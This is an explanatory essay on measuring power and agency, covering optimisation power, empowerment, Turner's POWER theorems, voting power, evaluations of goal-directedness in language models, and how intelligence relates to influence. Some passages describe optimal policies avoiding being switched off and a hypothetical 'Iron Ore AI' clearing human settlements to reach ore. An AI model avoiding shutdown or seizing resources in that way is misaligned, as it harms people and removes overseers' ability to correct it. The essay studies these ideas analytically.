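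Yudkowsky measures an agent by what it achieves. In *Optimization*, he proposes ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finding the share that are at least as good as the one that happened. The agent's *optimisation power*, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share. A burglar who opens the six-digit safe has hit a one-in-a-million target and so has about 20 bits, while one who fails has none.

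The burglar's 20 bits may come from a note with the code on it. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has far more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another reader describes a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors and electricity but would have no optimisation power, because it could not affect anything outside itself.

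When a reader objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in a single domain. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization" and suggests measuring it as optimisation power divided by the resources the agent used.

Dividing the bits an agent achieves by the resources it uses does not cleanly separate the agent's contribution from that of its resources. Suppose a program tries outcomes at random and keeps the best. It will typically achieve about 10 bits with 1,000 tries (0.01 bits per try) and about 20 bits with 1,000,000 tries (0.00002 bits per try), so the same program looks 500 times less efficient when it has more tries.

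It is also hard to say which resources to count. A reader of *Optimization* remarks that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he might manage only a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replies that this is why he speaks of "optimization processes" and not just of optimisers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. This answer is reasonable, but it means that we often have to credit the bits of optimization to a whole society, not just to the engineer who finishes the job.

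The number of bits also depends on what we compare the outcome with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several measures that use a default, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose both of the committee member's colleagues favour her motion and it passes. This counts as 1 bit of optimisation if we compare it with a coin toss. To measure her influence, we have to compare it with what would have happened if she had stayed at home, which gives 0 bits.

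A large effect can also count for very few bits. Another comment points out that an AI whose only goal is that a coin should not land heads can achieve at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. The measure covers only what the agent wanted, so it leaves out nearly all of this AI's influence.

### Measures that score the position

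Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, measure how much an agent could affect its surroundings from where it is, without asking what it wants. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message to an observer who sees only the state that results. *Empowerment* is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that it could send this way in *n* steps. Engineers call this the channel capacity from the actions to the later state:

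*E*ₙ(*s*) = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ ; *S*ₙ)

Here *s* is the starting state, *I* is the information that the actions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ share with the final state *S*ₙ, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. On an open grid, it has 25 possible two-step sequences of actions, but they lead to only 13 cells: its own, four that are one step away and eight that are two steps away. Its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. At the closed end of a narrow corridor, it can reach only three cells in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, however capable it is. If a gale carried it to a random cell whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero.

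The agent in the corridor can reach more cells over a longer period. Suppose the corridor is five cells long and opens through one wall of a very large hall. In 20 steps, the agent can reach all five corridor cells and 256 cells in the hall, for a total of 261 cells, or 8.03 bits. People who think capability is the main source of influence usually have in mind periods long enough for an agent to get out of a bad position, while people who stress access often think of a particular task and its permissions. Both groups may be describing the same agent, the first over 20 steps and the second over two.

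Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, but not how much those outcomes matter. A pianist choosing one of 88 keys has 6.5 bits of empowerment. An official who can only sign a form or leave it unsigned has at most 1 bit, even though his choice decides whether forty ships can dock.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* measures what it calls "intelligence power" with a similar quantity, the information that an agent's possible actions share with future states of the world. It argues that a high value requires the agent to predict the consequences of its actions. That seems too strong. If a toddler hits piano keys at random, a listener with perfect pitch can tell which keys he hit, so his actions share a lot of information with the sound. He would need to predict the consequences only if he wanted to play a tune.

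Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, bring goals back in. Their measure, which they call POWER, asks how well a perfect decision-maker could do from a given state, on average, if its goal were drawn at random:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from state *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer change it. *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for more patient agents. E is the average over the possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

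In a variant of the grid example, the agent has two moves and must then stay where it is forever. Each cell has a random value between 0 and 1. If the agent is very patient, only its final cell matters. The best of *n* reachable cells has an average value of *n*/(*n* + 1), so POWER is 3/4 (0.75) at the end of the corridor and 13/14 (about 0.93) on the open grid.

These figures assume perfect choices. An agent that picked its final cell blindly would average 0.5 in both places, so moving it from the corridor to the open grid would add nothing. Moving the perfect agent would add 0.18. Skill adds 0.25 in the corridor and 0.43 on the open grid. In this example, the extra value depends on both the agent and its position.

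The table summarises what each measure holds fixed and what it varies.

| Measure | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Dowding's power | The agent's resources and the rules | Other people's preferences |
| Universal intelligence | The agent's policy | The environment and its rewards |
| Optimisation power | The agent's preferences | The outcome, compared with a random or default one |
| Empowerment | The starting state and available actions | Which actions the agent chooses |
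| POWER | The starting state, with perfect choices | The agent's goal |

Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about which positions the best policies lead to. Suppose an agent can go left, to one final outcome, or right, to a choice of three. For every way of valuing the outcomes that makes the left one best, swapping the left outcome's value with each of the other three in turn gives three valuations that make a right-hand outcome best. If all these valuations are equally likely, going right is the best policy three times in four. Gallow's game with ten prizes, in which Sia usually refuses the first, has a similar structure.

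The general result applies when one choice keeps open a copy of every option the other does, plus others. For most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy then takes the choice with more options, where "most" means at least half of the ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the outcomes. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with very few options, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids it. The result gives precise conditions under which one form of instrumental convergence holds.

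The theorems are about optimal policies, which Turner and colleagues note that real training rarely produces. Turner later argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that training a system with rewards strengthens whatever habits earned them and doesn't necessarily make reward the system's goal. Bales and colleagues' objection to Gallow also applies, since people don't choose reward functions at random.

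*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that similar power-seeking tendencies appear in any decision process that people could redirect towards many different outcomes by changing its settings. This result covers more realistic systems, but it holds for most settings, not all, and a particular training run may not end in a typical one. *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (David Thorstad, 2024) argues that such theorems don't establish that AI agents are likely to seek power in a way that disempowers humanity.

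Keeping options open is also closer to Levinstein and Rushing's goal robust power, such as the traveller's taxi money, than to control over other people's resources. There is nobody else on the grid, and other people appear in the basic theory only as part of the environment.

### A vote without power

When other agents also make choices, an agent may hold a resource and get no power from it. The Council of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had six members in 1958. West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. When the Council used weighted voting, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other members all had even numbers of votes and so could never supply exactly 11.

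The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a member's power by counting the coalitions that win with its vote and would lose without it. Luxembourg's vote could make the difference only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes. Every other member had an even number of votes, so their total was never 11, and Luxembourg had no power by Banzhaf's measure.

We can therefore leave Luxembourg out when counting for the others. Seven combinations of the other five members win:

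- the three large states alone;
- the three large states with either Belgium or the Netherlands, which makes two combinations;
- all five states;
- any two large states with both Belgium and the Netherlands, which makes three combinations.

West Germany is essential in five combinations: the first, both of those with one smaller state, and the two of the last three that include it. France and Italy are also essential in five each. Belgium and the Netherlands are essential only in the last three. No state is essential when all five agree, because the proposal would still pass if any one of them left. The total is 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 21, so the Banzhaf shares are 5/21 for each large state, 3/21 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg. Belgium therefore had three fifths of West Germany's power with half as many votes.

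If the Council had required 13 votes instead of 12, Luxembourg would have gone from no power to a 1/9 share, the same as Belgium and the Netherlands, which each had twice its votes. Each large state would have had 2/9. Some of the Council's other rules did help Luxembourg. Proposals that did not come from the European Commission also needed at least four members in favour, so Luxembourg could provide the fourth. Where a decision had to be unanimous, it had a veto like every other member.

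Banzhaf's count measures the power that the rules give a seat, whoever sits in it. A brilliant minister from Luxembourg could still have influenced a decision by persuading the Belgian minister to change sides, but that influence would have come through Belgium's vote. The count also treats all combinations as equally likely, although some governments agree with each other far more often than others do. In Dowding's terms, having colleagues who usually agree with you is luck, not power.

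Even people with equal votes may not have equal influence. Dowding mentions studies of state supreme courts in the United States, where judges vote one after another. The courts sided with the first voters more often when the most senior judges voted first than when the order was reversed or random. A plausible explanation is that junior judges are reluctant to contradict senior colleagues who have already voted.

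### The three-way duel

Greater skill can even leave an agent worse off. Suppose three people fight a duel with pistols until only one is left. Ada hits her target one time in three, Ben two times in three, and Cleo never misses. They know one another's skill, and each wants only to survive. They shoot in turn, Ada first, then Ben, then Cleo, and anyone may miss on purpose.

Ada should fire her first shot into the ground. If she killed Ben, Cleo would kill her next. If she killed Cleo, Ben would shoot first in the duel that followed, and Ada would survive only 1 time in 7. If she hits no one, Ben has to shoot at Cleo, because Cleo would otherwise shoot him as the more dangerous of her two opponents.

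Ben hits Cleo with probability 2/3. Ada then has the first shot against Ben. If *p* is her chance of winning from there, she either hits at once or they both miss and she is back where she started, so *p* = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)*p*, which gives *p* = 3/7. If Ben misses Cleo, which happens with probability 1/3, Cleo kills him and Ada gets one shot at her. If Ada misses, Cleo kills her too. Their chances of survival are therefore:

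- Ada: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%
- Ben: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or about 38%
- Cleo: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or about 22%

Cleo, the best shot, is the least likely to survive, and Ada, the worst shot, is the most likely. Ada would lower her own chance to about 31% if she tried to hit Cleo with her first shot. Cleo is at risk because both of the others know how dangerous she is, and one of them has a strong reason to shoot at her before she can act. In a duel with Ada alone, Cleo would survive two times in three even if Ada shot first.

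A different shooting order can reverse the result. If Cleo shoots before Ben, she kills him, and Ada gets one shot at her. Cleo then survives with probability 2/3 and Ada with probability 1/3. If the three draw lots for the order, Cleo comes before Ben half the time. Cleo, the best shot, then again has the highest overall chance of surviving, at 28/63, against 23/63 for Ada and 12/63 for Ben.

Cleo does even better if she can hide her skill. Suppose Ada still shoots first, but she and Ben both believe that Cleo's pistol is empty. They have no reason to shoot at her, so they shoot at each other until one of them dies. Given the firing order, Cleo always has the next turn, and she kills the survivor. She is certain to live if she holds her fire until then and they keep believing her pistol is empty. If they learn the truth while both are alive and it is Ada's turn, Cleo's chance of surviving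 falls back to 14/63.

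## Whether a more capable system is more of an agent

Cleo is dangerous in the duel because she wants to survive and plans her shots. A pistol clamped in a vice may also hit the same spot every time, but nobody would gain by shooting at it first, since anyone can step out of its line of fire. The pistol is accurate but isn't an agent, because it doesn't act to achieve goals. The arguments that a capable AI would acquire money, allies and computing power all assume that it does, so it matters whether systems tend to become agents as they become more capable.

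### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, treat agency as something a system can have more or less of in several respects. They list seven capacities:

- **representation**: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it;
- **goal-directedness**: having or acquiring goals and spending energy or thought on reaching them;
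- **expectation**: assigning an expected value to each available behaviour;
- **decision-making**: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria;
- **planning and self-monitoring**: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time;
- **learning**: noticing when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations;
- **autonomy**: doing all this more or less without outside control.

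A system's *agential profile* is how far it has each of these capacities. Chai and Railton describe a sponge larva, a robot vacuum cleaner and an AI agent that buys a cinema ticket for its user, but do not grade them on each one. The table gives the grades that their descriptions suggest.

| Capacity | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner | AI agent buying a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detects light and nearby threats | Maps the room and measures dust | Takes in film listings, reviews and the user's tastes |
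| Goal-directedness | Seeks a place to anchor on a reef | Removes dust | Pursues the purchase its user asked for |
| Expectation | Little or none | Little | Compares the likely results of several choices |
| Decision-making | Swims towards light, dodges threats | Starts and stops as dust levels change | Picks a film, a cinema and a time |
| Planning | None | Little | Works out the steps and revises them |
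| Learning | Little | Learns the layout by wandering | Learns preferences from earlier requests |
| Autonomy | Nobody directs it | Runs unattended on a built-in task | Chooses the steps but not the end |

The AI agent is ahead in most rows, but the larva arguably has more autonomy, since nobody sent it to the reef. If one system is ahead in every row, we can call it more of an agent. Otherwise the answer depends on which capacities we care about. Some gains in capability, such as getting better at planning, raise a system's profile almost by definition. Other gains don't affect it. For example, the ticket agent could learn to summarise reviews in forty more languages without becoming more of an agent.

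### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton argue that agency and intelligence develop together. An agent acts because it expects a certain result. If something else happens, it can correct the expectation, so each action is also an experiment. With better expectations it can solve harder problems, which lets it act in more situations and learn from those too. They think evolution worked this way, starting from organisms with as little agency and intelligence as a larva.

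Chai and Railton's example from AI is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go without records of human games and found entirely new moves. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton conclude that the more freely it could act within the game, the more feedback it received and the more deeply it could learn.

This is good evidence that acting can make a system more capable, but it doesn't show that becoming more capable makes a system more of an agent. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, suggests that it doesn't have to. Chai and Railton mention it as a system that people don't usually consider an agent, because it only makes predictions. It learned from experiments that biologists had already done, so their actions supplied the feedback.

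The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act on the world successfully while understanding nothing. In a 2004 paper with J. W. Sanders, he proposed that an agent is something that interacts with its environment, can change its own state without a prompt from outside, and can change the rules that govern those changes. A vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room nearly meets these conditions.

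Much of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Floridi reserves it for things that involve understanding, while Chai and Railton use it for flexible problem-solving. The two accounts are compatible if we ask only about capability. Both allow a vacuum cleaner to be a modest kind of agent that does one job adequately. But on Floridi's account, we can't conclude that a system has a mind like ours because it acts effectively.

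### Tools under pressure to become agents

Great capability might also come without much agency. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like a route planner, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, developed a fuller version called "Comprehensive AI Services". He imagined a large collection of services that each do a particular job, including developing new services. A shipping company might use one to forecast storms, another to plan routes and a third to draft contracts. Together the services could do everything that people expect of a superintelligence, but no single system would pursue its own long-term plan for the company or the world. Some services could be agents, as long as their tasks were limited in scope and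 time.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that there is pressure to turn tools into agents. His economic argument is that a person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets its system act directly will be faster and cheaper. A trading program that needed approval for every trade would lose to one that didn't. He also argued that agents learn better, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. This argument resembles Chai and Railton's.

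The economic prediction has held up well. Chai and Railton cite an IBM and Morning Consult survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes much of the agentic capability of current systems to deliberate training by the companies that make the models. They reward a model for completing tasks whose results a program can check, which improves its ability to make multi-step plans and use software tools.

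That history supports Gwern's view that agents would win customers, but it also shows that systems became agents because companies wanted agency and trained for it, not simply because the systems became more skilled. A company that wanted a very capable adviser with a low agential profile could presumably train for that too, but it would then have to accept being slower than its rivals.

Keeping each service limited may not be enough either. Chai and Railton point out that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. If the shipping company connects its three services so that a storm forecast triggers a new route, which triggers a new contract, the combined system has something like expectation, planning and decision-making, though no single service has all three.

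### Productive desires

Some writers think agency could appear even if nobody trains for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) suggests that the same increases in scale that make systems better at coding might also make them goal-directed. Bostrom wrote that agent-like behaviour could "emerge spontaneously" when a system runs a powerful enough search for solutions.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent in this way. It uses a standard philosophical model in which an action requires both beliefs, which represent how the world is, and desires, which dispose an agent to change it. Better beliefs make it easier for an agent to satisfy its desires, as a better map makes it easier to reach a destination, but they don't supply the desires.

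The paper calls a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because when the rabbit finds salad it forms a new desire to eat it. AlphaZero's desire, if we can call it that, is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. From this it can derive a desire to move a pawn, but no desire about anything off the board. If it had the more productive desire to win chess *matches*, it would try to persuade people to play against it. A cat is therefore a far more general agent than AlphaZero, although AlphaZero is superhuman at the one thing it does.

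The rest of the argument has three steps. First, the world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. Looking out of the window can show someone whether it is raining, but it can't make them want rain. Second, an agent can therefore derive new desires only from those it already has, unless something outside it, such as a programmer or natural selection, provides them. Third, a narrow desire can't give rise to a broader one. AlphaZero will never start wanting to make paperclips, however good it becomes at chess, but a paperclip-maker might well take up chess if winning would get it more paperclips.

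If the premises are right, greater capability alone does not make a narrow agent general. But the argument rules out less than it seems to, because it makes an exception for any outside influence, and training is an outside influence. We could describe a modern language-model agent as having a desire to do whatever its user asks. That desire is very productive, because it yields a desire to buy a cinema ticket on Monday and to draft a contract on Tuesday. The model has it because a company trained it that way, not because it derived the desire from a narrower one.

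Natural selection is another awkward exception. Rabbits evolved broad desires without a programmer, from distant ancestors hardly more versatile than the larva. Inherited changes appeared by accident, and the helpful ones survived. AI systems that made imperfect copies of themselves might acquire broader desires in the same way.

The paper describes a system that would become dangerous without acquiring any new desires. "Iron Ore AI" desires to produce pig iron from iron ore. This desire is productive from the start, but the system initially has so little intelligence that its makers mistake it for a specialised tool. As it improves, it learns that there is ore under human settlements, that removing the settlements is the best way to reach it, and that people will resist. Greater capability here reveals general agency that the system already had. The paper argues that such a system is unlikely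 to be built by mistake, because only someone who wanted a general agent would build one, but this is less reassuring now that so many companies want one.

### Measuring how far models use what they have

A system may have the skill to do a task and a goal that calls for the skill, but not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this separately from capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

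goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get if it used its relevant capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use and a score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. For a 9 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine is off by about 0.3 cm. Picking two of five blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.4 cm but builds towers that average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

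To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues tested the models on each part of the job separately. For example, they asked a model only to find the height of one block, recorded its errors, and then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building. They did the same for three harder tasks. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. The last task combined building with measuring.

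The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not use their capabilities fully, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but continued without doing so.

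Goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which ones to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on that task, but scored highly because they did about as well as their skills allowed. If a model gains a skill and doesn't use it, its score falls, because *R*\* rises while *R* stays the same.

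The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below what its skills allowed. The consistent rankings suggest that the score reflects a real trait of the models, though all the evidence comes from one toy world of blocks.

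### Unwilling or unable

A low score is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing that aim quite effectively. They compare this to how people and animals trade off their explicit goals against background ones such as saving energy. If the models were trained this way, a low score shows that the model only partly pursued the goal in its instructions, which is different from being less of an agent.

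Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this sort of ambiguity is unavoidable. Observers who see a mouse run towards some cheese can't tell whether it wants that particular cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player who wins may have wanted simply to win or to win within the hour. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each shows only how well some model of the agent fits its behaviour. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could, in theory, avoid a problem with earlier measures, which confused having a goal with being able to reach it. Their conclusion about objectivity seems too strong, because we can test some of these descriptions against each other by moving the cheese or feeding the mouse, although we will never test them all.

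Nobody appears to have repeated the blocks experiment with newer models, but several later studies look at similar failures. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four recent models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Each week the models had to write down what they thought was happening before placing an order. A score of 0 meant doing as well as a simple rule that ignores all the warning signs, and 1 meant matching a program that calculated exact probabilities from the same information the models had.

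Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the rule that ignored the signs. Those two had spotted the problems slightly faster than the others. They also ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, and seem to have lost money by spending too much on air freight. Flying in a unit cost $15 and missing a sale cost $20, so air freight was worth buying only for units that the importer was fairly likely to need. A model that flies in too much stock is pursuing its goal with poor judgement rather than too little effort, and the remedy is more skill.

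*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) offers similar evidence. It used a language model to rate how strongly each passage of reasoning expressed an intention to explore new options, then compared the ratings with what the models did. In reasoning models, the ratings did not correlate with two measures of exploration and correlated only weakly with a third. The paper describes this as a gap between intention and *ability*. If the same gap exists with the blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro may have stopped measuring because it was bad at turning an intention into a series of actions.

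AI agents often explore too little. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found too little exploration in 38 of them. Training models to complete tasks may make them explore less. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model, found 28.5% of the things worth discovering in its test environments before this training and 18.8% afterwards. Since agents learn from what they discover by acting, a model could become better at its tasks but worse at something Chai and Railton consider central to agency.

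Looking inside the model is a more direct way to separate ignorance from indifference. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B mazes to cross. They trained a second program to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity, including the walls, the goal and the model's own position. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. Some of these matches must be chance, since there are only four directions to move in, but the a result suggests that many failures came from a mistaken map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

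The same model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues guess that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. If so, a habit from its training was competing with the goal in its instructions.

### Whether the ends are its own

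A more skilled agent can do more things intentionally. A burglar who knows the code opens the safe intentionally in Mele's sense, while a passer-by who guesses it by luck does not. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that intentions affect a person's thinking and behaviour more than desires do. Someone who wants to hear a concert on Friday may do nothing about it, but someone who intends to go stops debating the matter, turns down other invitations and looks up the trains. An agent that plans better can form and carry out more such intentions, and keep to them for longer.

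AI agents have some of this capacity, though how much is uncertain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale for a system's sense of purpose, which runs from reacting, through restating a goal but being easily distracted from it, to keeping a goal despite distractions. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents still drift from their goals as errors build up over long tasks. Greater capability could well eliminate this drift.

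Greater capability would not settle whose goals a system pursues. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is guiding its own movement, and that much agency requires little intelligence. But Frankfurt thought that people can also have attitudes toward their own desires. One drug addict may be glad of his craving, while another with the same craving wishes it would stop moving him to act. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire that is in an important sense not his own. He might be cunning and patient in getting the drug, but becoming better at it would not make the desire any more his.

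Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of today's AI agents, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination. The taxi chooses the lanes and turns, but would drive to any other address just as readily. Having goals that came from someone else doesn't settle whether something is an agent, though. A pianist hired for a wedding can refuse the job, but if she takes it, she plays the pieces the couple choose, and she may have taken up the piano only because her parents made her. On Frankfurt's account, what matters is whether she now endorses what she is doing.

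Choosing a goal is not enough to make it one's own. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a model called Centaur pick their own goals in a learning task, and found that they picked very differently from people. But the models chose goals because somebody had asked them to. Asking a model whether it endorses its goals would give weak evidence, because what models write about their intentions can be a poor guide to what they do.

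Whether a system owns its ends affects whose effective agency increases as the system becomes more capable. If the taxi drives better and still goes wherever its passenger says, the passenger can achieve more of her aims. But a system can gain power for itself without owning its ends. Iron Ore AI got its goal from its makers and may have no view about whether pig iron is worth having. It would still have a reason to clear the settlements if it kept pursuing the goal and was capable enough to work out how.

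## What education and intelligence do for people's influence

Iron Ore AI is imaginary, so nobody can observe how its influence changes as it becomes more capable, but researchers can study the same change in people. Education is a good test of whether capability brings influence, because it improves what people can do without directly giving them an office, money or allies.

Schooling can raise someone's influence in several ways at once, so it isn't a clean test of whether capability does. Suppose a clerk at the port takes evening classes in navigation. She learns enough about tides to notice that the channel is silting up, and her warning sends the dredger to the right place. Her certificate allows her to apply for the official's job when he retires. A classmate who works at the transport ministry now takes her calls. After passing a difficult exam, she also starts to question closures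 she used to accept in silence.

Schooling can increase influence through skill, credentials, contacts or the confidence to act. Only skill supports the view that capability itself brings influence. A clerk with a forged certificate could get the official's job if nobody checked, and one who learned nothing in class could still make a friend at the ministry. A clerk who gained confidence may be using knowledge she already had. Credentials are the hardest to classify, because employers often ask for them as a sign of skill. Even when a certificate reflects skill, it only gets the clerk the job, and her power to close the harbour comes from the law.

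Political scientists disagree about whether and how education increases political participation. *Education and Political Participation* (Willeck and Mendelberg, 2021) describes a standard theory in which school teaches people skills they need in politics, such as following the news and working out how to register to vote. A rival theory is that school slowly forms habits and attitudes, including the belief that a good citizen votes. Sceptics think education has no effect of its own and is only a marker of social status.

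### What intelligence predicts

Studies of intelligence come closer to isolating skill, because most people never show anyone their test scores, so the scores don't serve as a credential like a diploma. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) combines the results of many such studies from Western countries. The studies tested people before about age 25 and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later, so success can't have caused the scores. The paper also collects other researchers' results on leadership and negotiation. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

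| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 59 |
| Level of occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
| Becoming a leader in a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

If intelligence and income both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that someone in the top half for intelligence has a 56% chance of being in the top half for income, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Their chance of being in the top half for education is 69%. The relation gets weaker as the outcomes become less like a test. It is weakest for negotiation, the outcome in the table closest to power over other people. This counts against the idea that intelligence turns into power through bargaining, but the five negotiation studies included only 862 people.

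Parents' income predicts a person's own income about as well as intelligence does, also with a correlation of 0.20. Strenze finds that intelligence still predicts success among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and incomes, so the link can't arise only because children from rich homes do better both on tests and in life. Family background also matters among people with similar test scores. *Cognitive ability has powerful, widespread and robust effects on social stratification* (Marks, 2022) uses two large American surveys to make a stronger case for ability.

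Strenze also considers the possibility that high scorers get better positions because colleges and employers choose people by their test scores, whether or not the tests measure anything useful. American colleges, for example, admit students largely on SAT and ACT scores, which correlate strongly with intelligence test scores.

### Top earners, politicians and chief executives

Patel's remark that physicists don't run the world was about people at the very top, and we can infer little about them from a population average. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score higher than that of about 84% of the population. The best-paid 1% scored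 slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

High-status jobs showed a similar but weaker pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between groups such as accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. A University of Amsterdam announcement (2023) suggests that luck and social background play a large part. According to the announcement, the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

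The plateau may not exist elsewhere. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with similar military tests in Finland, where even his most restricted sample had 336,000 men. He found that ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. The average test result was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1% of earners. The paper is a very preliminary draft, and Terviö calls the difference between the two countries a mystery. He counted business income as well as wages, which might contribute to the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

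Neither result measures influence directly, since people can earn a lot while changing little outside their own work. Elected office is a better measure. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, studied all of Sweden's municipal politicians and found them "significantly smarter and better leaders" on average than the people they represent. In the published version (2017), they report that this holds even after accounting for family background. The politicians also came from rich and poor homes in roughly the same proportions as everyone else, so these offices don't simply go to well-educated children of the elite. The study doesn't show whether the more capable politicians got more done once elected.

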